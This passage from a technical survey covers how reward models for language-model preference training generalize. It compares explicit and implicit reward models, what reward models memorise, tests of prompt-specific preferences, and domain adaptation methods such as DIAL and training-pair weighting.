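In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets and tested each on five others. The two types did equally well on the training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

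In tests that changed one thing at a time, the implicit model also did worse when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, with the same annotators, and when a different language model answered the same kind of prompt. The difference affected later training too. After two further rounds of DPO on answers labelled by a reward model, a small chatbot won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 when the explicit model supplied the labels and 11.1% when the implicit one did.

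Razin and colleagues trace the difference to the exact words of the training answers. With the representations held fixed, a training step on one pair changes an explicit model's score for a new answer in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\ h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle,$$

where each h is the representation of a prompt and answer together. An answer that means the same as the chosen one usually has a similar representation, so its score rises too, even if it shares no words with the chosen one. An implicit model raises the probability of the chosen answer's particular tokens, which can lower the probability of other tokens that would have fitted in the same place. A paraphrase can therefore lose score because the original gained it.

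In their clearest experiment, they trained explicit and implicit models to prefer answers that agree with a statement over those that disagree. Both types had perfect accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation, that implicit models have a harder job because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle in which a route must visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but never produced one, so it had learned to judge routes without learning to write them.

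Explicit models don't always transfer better, however. The table shows Razin and colleagues' average accuracies for six base models.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
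| Mathematics | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models' lead on mathematics and code after training on chat remains unexplained. Lin and colleagues tested on chat, web answers and summaries, which are closer to the training data, so the two sets of results don't conflict. An explicit model is the safer choice when the wording is new but the kind of task is familiar. A developer whose target task is further from the training data should test both.

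After training on mathematics, neither type did much better than guessing on chat and code. Training on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board had transferred well to chat, but forum readers also reward clear, concise answers, while the mathematics pairs here only distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model with a scoring layer can still learn the peculiarities of its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured which pairs a model has to memorise because it couldn't have predicted their labels from the other pairs. They trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model, leaving out a different group of users each time, so that 20 copies trained on any given pair and five did not. If the 20 copies give the correct label an average probability of 0.9 and the other five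 give it 0.3, the pair's memorisation score is the difference, 0.6.

The experiment used two datasets in which people rated answers to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs of answers from 21 language models, and Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, all from one model. The researchers then looked for features of the pairs that predict memorisation.

In PRISM, the most important feature was which language model had written each answer. The reward models learned to favour the style of certain language models and had to memorise the pairs in which a user preferred an answer from a less popular model. This is partly justified, since people also preferred those language models on average. But favouring their style is little help in judging a new model's answers, just as learning to spot AI authorship doesn't help when both texts are machine-written.

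In Community Alignment, the reward models memorised the preference pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users didn't differ from the rest in their English or topics. Almost all of them were recruited in a second round, so the models had apparently learned an artefact of how the dataset was collected.

The reward models also relied on simple rules for pairs they hadn't seen. They favoured answers that were longer, more complex or compliant with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as when the user preferred a one-word answer or a refusal. On a new dataset, a model has memorised none of the exceptions, so it can only apply the rules.

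Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models memorised pairs in which the user had a strong preference, although those should be the easiest to predict. They consider this wasteful, because a model should save its memory for difficult cases. In PRISM, the training loss depends on how strong the user's preference was, which may explain part of this result. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the models had no direct information about preference strength.

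All of these findings are associations, and the estimates for unseen pairs rest on only five copies each. A smaller experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but much larger models may differ. The researchers recommend leaving whole groups of users or language models out of the training data and testing on them, because a model can score better on an ordinary test of held-out pairs by recognising the same 21 writers.

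### When users want different answers

Even a reward model without these shortcuts must account for differences in what users want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust when the prompt states a preference. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. Another step produced a prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

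Each of the four answers is the right one for one of the four prompts, so a model that ranks the answers the same way for every prompt does no better than guessing. For example, a model that always preferred the longest answer would pick the best of the four 25% of the time and get 50% of pairs right. The test is therefore a good check on whether a model uses the prompt at all.

The best of 24 reward models, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, was right on 70.0% of pairs and picked the best of four answers 49.2% of the time. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, prompted to rank the answers, scored about the same, at 69.8% and 49.3%. These scores are well above chance but far below the 84.1% that a Skywork model of the same size reached on RewardBench 2.

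The test also supports using a scoring layer. The Tülu 3 project's explicit reward model got 62.7% of pairs right, compared with 55.4% for the project's DPO model used as an implicit reward model.

Zhou and Li also checked how often a model ranked all four answers the same way for a prompt and its two paraphrases. The Skywork model did so 58% of the time and the large Qwen3 model only 16%. A model that ignored the prompt would score 100%, so consistency means little unless the model is also accurate. The Skywork model was clearly more consistent than a prompted model of similar accuracy.

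Language models wrote both the answers and the prompts, so real users' requests may be harder or easier to satisfy. The prompts also state what the user wants, which many real prompts don't.

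## Adapting a reward model to a new domain without new human labels

Some reward models work in a new domain without adaptation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained reward models on people's comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with individual labellers on 66.5% of the news pairs, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

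The transfer was less complete than these figures suggest, because length predicts the labels better on news than on Reddit. Always choosing the longer summary matched 62.4% of labels on news and 56.9% on Reddit. The reward model beat this rule by only 4.1 percentage points on news, compared with 12.8 on Reddit. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the new version less than two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three quarters of the time.

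Still, the reward model was useful for training. A summariser trained with it on Reddit posts alone scored 5.25 out of 7 on news articles, while one trained only to imitate human-written Reddit summaries scored 4.41. A model trained on human-written news summaries scored 5.40, but its summaries were almost twice as long.

### Matching two domains with DIAL

A developer who has only unlabelled text from the new (target) domain can try to train the reward model to represent it similarly to text from the original (source) domain. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL, which needs labelled pairs from the source domain and unlabelled prompts and answers from the target domain. The language model has two output layers, called heads. The reward head scores answers, and the critic head estimates how far apart the two domains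 are in the model's internal representations.

The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the source and target representations, which is the smallest average movement that turns one set of points into the other. If the source representations were the numbers 0 and 1 and the target ones were 3 and 4, each point would have to move by 3, so the distance would be 3. To estimate the distance, the critic assigns each text a number and makes the average for source texts exceed the average for target texts by as much as possible. Its output must not change faster than its input, because otherwise it could widen the gap without limit by multiplying all its numbers.

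In slightly simplified notation, the combined loss is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \max_{\psi}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\left[\,\bar d_{\text{source}}-\bar d_{\text{target}}-\gamma\,G\,\right].$$

θ stands for the language model's weights, φ for the reward head's and ψ for the critic's. The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the source pairs, and it teaches the model which answers are better. The difference between the two averages is the estimated distance. Training updates the critic's weights to increase this distance and the language model's weights to reduce it. G is a penalty that keeps the critic's slope close to 1. Wu and Choudhury set λ to 0.01 and γ to 1, and updated the critic three times for each update of the language model.

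If this works, good target answers end up near good source answers, and the reward head can score them without training on target labels. Wu and Choudhury tested it with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The first three rows of the table give average accuracies, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Source → target | Source labels only | Plus predicting target text | DIAL | Target labels |
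|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers → Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Reddit answers rewritten in formal English → the originals | 67.1% | 64.7% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples → the full dataset | 84.5% | 73.3% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student arguments → full essays | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

On translations, DIAL did as well as training on labelled target pairs. However, the target answers in the first three settings are altered copies of the source data or more examples from the same dataset. What makes an answer good hardly changes, so these settings test transfer to a different surface form more than to a new domain. Safety accuracy varied with the choice of the ten examples, ranging between 85% and 97% across three different sets.

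The essays are a harder test because the source texts are passages of about 10 to 100 words, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, while the target essays run to several hundred words. DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap to a model trained on essay scores. Continuing to train the model to predict essay text did as well by rank correlation, and so did training it to reproduce the better source passages, without using any essays (0.562). DIAL was slightly ahead only on linear correlation, at 0.577 against 0.567 for both other methods. The source labels may also have been noisy, because the researchers paired passages from neighbouring score levels.

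DIAL can also make a model rely less on a shortcut. In an artificial task, the model had to pick the odd one out from five foods, four of which belonged to one category. A model trained only on lists of mostly fruit can succeed by choosing whatever isn't a fruit, but that rule doesn't help with lists of mostly vegetables. Across 20 combinations of categories, average accuracy on the new category was 31.8% with source-only training and 55.9% with DIAL, compared with 20% for guessing. The rule "not a fruit" gives nearly every item in a vegetable list a high score, while only one item in five scored high in the source. DIAL probably helps because matching the two domains discourages this difference.

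### When matching does harm

Matching can also pair good target texts with bad source texts. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which each item is a number. Source items are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are good. Target items are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are good. The rule "good if between −0.5 and 1.5" is right about all of them. Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number makes the two sets match perfectly, since both then fill the range from 0 to 1. But the good source items are now above 0.5 and the good target items below it, so any rule that is right about every source item is wrong about every target item.

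Wu and Choudhury prove that error on the target domain is at most the error on the source domain plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' texts. Training can't change that distance. DIAL instead shrinks the distance between the texts' representations, so the proof doesn't rule out a reversal like the one in Zhao and colleagues' example. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that a model may match the domains without transferring the right concept.

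Matching the two domains' representations also does harm when one domain has a larger share of good texts than the other. Suppose half of the source texts are good but only a fifth of the target texts are. Once the representations match, any cutoff labels the same share of texts good in each domain. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source will therefore call half of the target texts good, so it must be wrong about at least 30% of the target texts. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower bound on the combined source and target error, and this bound rises as the matching improves.

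A reward model only has to rank answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the right share of good texts. But matching can still disturb its ranking. If the source is hobby fiction of mixed quality and the target is prize-winning fiction, matching pushes some prize-winning stories towards the weak hobby stories, and the critic's loss doesn't ensure that these are the weakest prize-winners. Unlabelled stories also can't correct a label shift, such as a change from hobby readers to professional editors.

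### Preference tuning away from home

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, also studied transfer from Reddit summaries to news. They mainly tested models that write summaries, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models. They compared five training methods, usually after first training the model to copy human-written summaries. Three of the methods were DPO, KTO, which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, and ORPO, which trains the model both to copy the chosen answer and to make it more likely than the rejected one. The other two, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), use a separate reward model.

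The table shows how often GPT-5-nano, as a judge, preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summaries to human-written ones. The last two columns give results on news after adaptation. For the first, the model also learned to imitate human-written news summaries before preference training. For the second, it learned from machine-generated news data.

| Training | Reddit | News | News, with human news summaries | News, with machine-made data |
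|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | – | – |
| Copying only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 55.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

DPO's score fell the most from Reddit to news, by 31.8 points, and KTO's fell by 30.0. Without the first stage of training, in which the models copied summaries, the drops grew to 46.9 and 38.0 points. GRPO's score fell by 3.8 points. PPO did better on news than on Reddit (59.7% against 44.3%). The researchers attribute this partly to PPO forgetting what it had learned about Reddit.

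DPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news, although Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods such as DPO are brittle. From Reddit to news, DPO mostly lost an advantage it had only on Reddit. The untrained Llama model also dropped by 29 points, so much of the loss reflects how hard the news task was for Llama. When OLMo 3, another open model, was trained with DPO on Reddit data alone, its scores on Reddit and news were within about a point of each other.

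On advice forums, changing the subject had little effect on the win rate. Llama trained with DPO on answers from Reddit's AskEngineers board won 60.7% of comparisons there and 61.5% on AskCulinary, much as StackExchange votes on one subject had transferred to others. But the judge's ratings may not have reflected a change in style. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model wrote mostly about smoke, burning fat and the risk of fire. When the researchers instructed the judge to expect a professional cook's answer without engineering jargon, the win rate on cooking questions fell to 57.6%.

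### Machine-made labels and their cost in diversity

To make labels for the target domain without people, Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer each target prompt and marked its answer as better than the original human one without comparing the two. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano agreed with the label 96.5% of the time for news and 97.5% for cooking. GPT-5-nano also scored the final models, so training on these labels taught the models to write answers it would rate highly.

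A better teacher model explains only part of the gain. DPO's win rate on news was 58.1% with the original Reddit data, 62.9% with Reddit data machine-made in the same way as the news data, and 78.5% with the machine-made news data. A tenth of the machine-made news data worked about as well as all of it. On cooking questions, machine-made labels raised DPO's win rate to 75.5%, or 79.0% with the judge whose standard was a cook's answer.

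The preference pairs added nothing for Llama on news. Training it only to copy the larger model's summaries gave 83.4%, more than any version also trained on the pairs. These pairs would be a poor way to teach a reward model general judgement, because every chosen answer is machine-written and every rejected one is human-written. The model could learn to prefer machine-written text, the reverse of the shortcut in the expert-edit data. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test their reward models on human preferences in the target domain.

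The models also lost variety. The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between summaries. Llama scored 0.46 after training to copy Reddit summaries and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit pairs. With machine-made news data, copying, DPO, KTO and ORPO all scored between 0.07 and 0.08, while PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25. Articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all produced summaries that began "The article discusses". This repetition may be acceptable in news summaries, but it would be a serious fault in a model that writes stories.

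### Weighting training pairs by their value for a target

If a developer has some labelled pairs from the target domain, they can show which of the existing training pairs are useful there. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every training pair a weight $w_i$, which starts at 1 and multiplies that pair's Bradley-Terry loss. They train the reward model for a while and measure its loss on the target pairs, $L_{\text{target}}$. Then they calculate how that loss would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more or less, and update the weights:

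$$w_i \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\ w_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i}\right).$$

The constant η sets the step size. Pairs that helped on the target gain weight, while those that did harm lose weight and may drop out. The derivative has to account for how the weight affected later training steps, which takes a lot of computation. The researchers usually divide training into ten segments and follow the effect only within each segment.

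They applied this to 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena, with mathematics, science and coding answers as the target. They used 6,796 labelled target pairs to learn the weights and another 6,796 for testing. The loss of a model with half a billion parameters fell from 0.663 to 0.557, which means the typical probability it gave the correct label rose from about 52% to about 57%. Giving every pair a probability of 50% would produce a loss of 0.693. This is a clear improvement, but the reward model was still weak, and the paper doesn't report its pairwise accuracy.

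In a separate comparison, weighting the pairs reached a loss of 0.578, while the best method for selecting a subset of them reached 0.619. Selection can also create a new shortcut, such as favoring shorter answers. The shorter answer won in 40% of the full dataset, but in 81% of the tenth that one method rated most useful. A model trained on that tenth had a loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing.

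Driss and colleagues also say that weighting works better than training directly on the target pairs. However, they got their best results by using 250 target pairs to learn the weights and adding the rest to the training data, so weighting supplements target training more than it replaces it.

Weighting can help with unreliable labels too. Adding 110,000 pairs labelled by Gemini to 45,000 human-labelled ones didn't improve on the human labels alone until the pairs were weighted. Weights learned with the small model also helped models of up to 7 billion parameters. A simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text worked on new pairs, so a developer needn't relearn the weights for each new model or batch of data. But the weights can overfit. With 3,000 target pairs of expert questions, the first few updates lowered the test loss and later ones raised it.

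This method uses the target labels to decide how much weight each source preference gets, whereas DIAL makes the two domains look alike. It can ignore a source preference that conflicts with the target labels, but it can't reverse that preference, because weights are never negative. If no source pair rewards the qualities preferred in the target domain, the method has no useful pairs to give more weight.

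### What each method needs from the new domain

| Method | Labelled target pairs | Other target text |
|---|---|---|
| Using the reward model unchanged | None | None |
| DIAL | None | Prompts and answers |
| Copying target answers before preference training | None | Prompts and human-written answers |
| Machine-made labels | None | Prompts and human-written answers, plus a stronger model to write new ones |
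| Weighting the training pairs | Hundreds to thousands | None |

The anchoring method of Le and colleagues belongs with the first row, since it uses no target examples at any stage of training.

A small number of labels may help more than any label-free method. *GRAM* (2025) first trains a reward model on unlabelled data and then fine-tunes it for a particular task. With 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, about as good as a model trained on 92,000 pairs. For the student essays, where label-free adaptation recovered little, a developer would probably do better to pay for a few thousand labels.

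A developer who trains without target labels still needs some for testing. The developer can't tell from the training loss whether the model ranks the new texts correctly or backwards, because the distance between the two domains can shrink to zero in either case. About 400 labelled pairs are enough to measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points.
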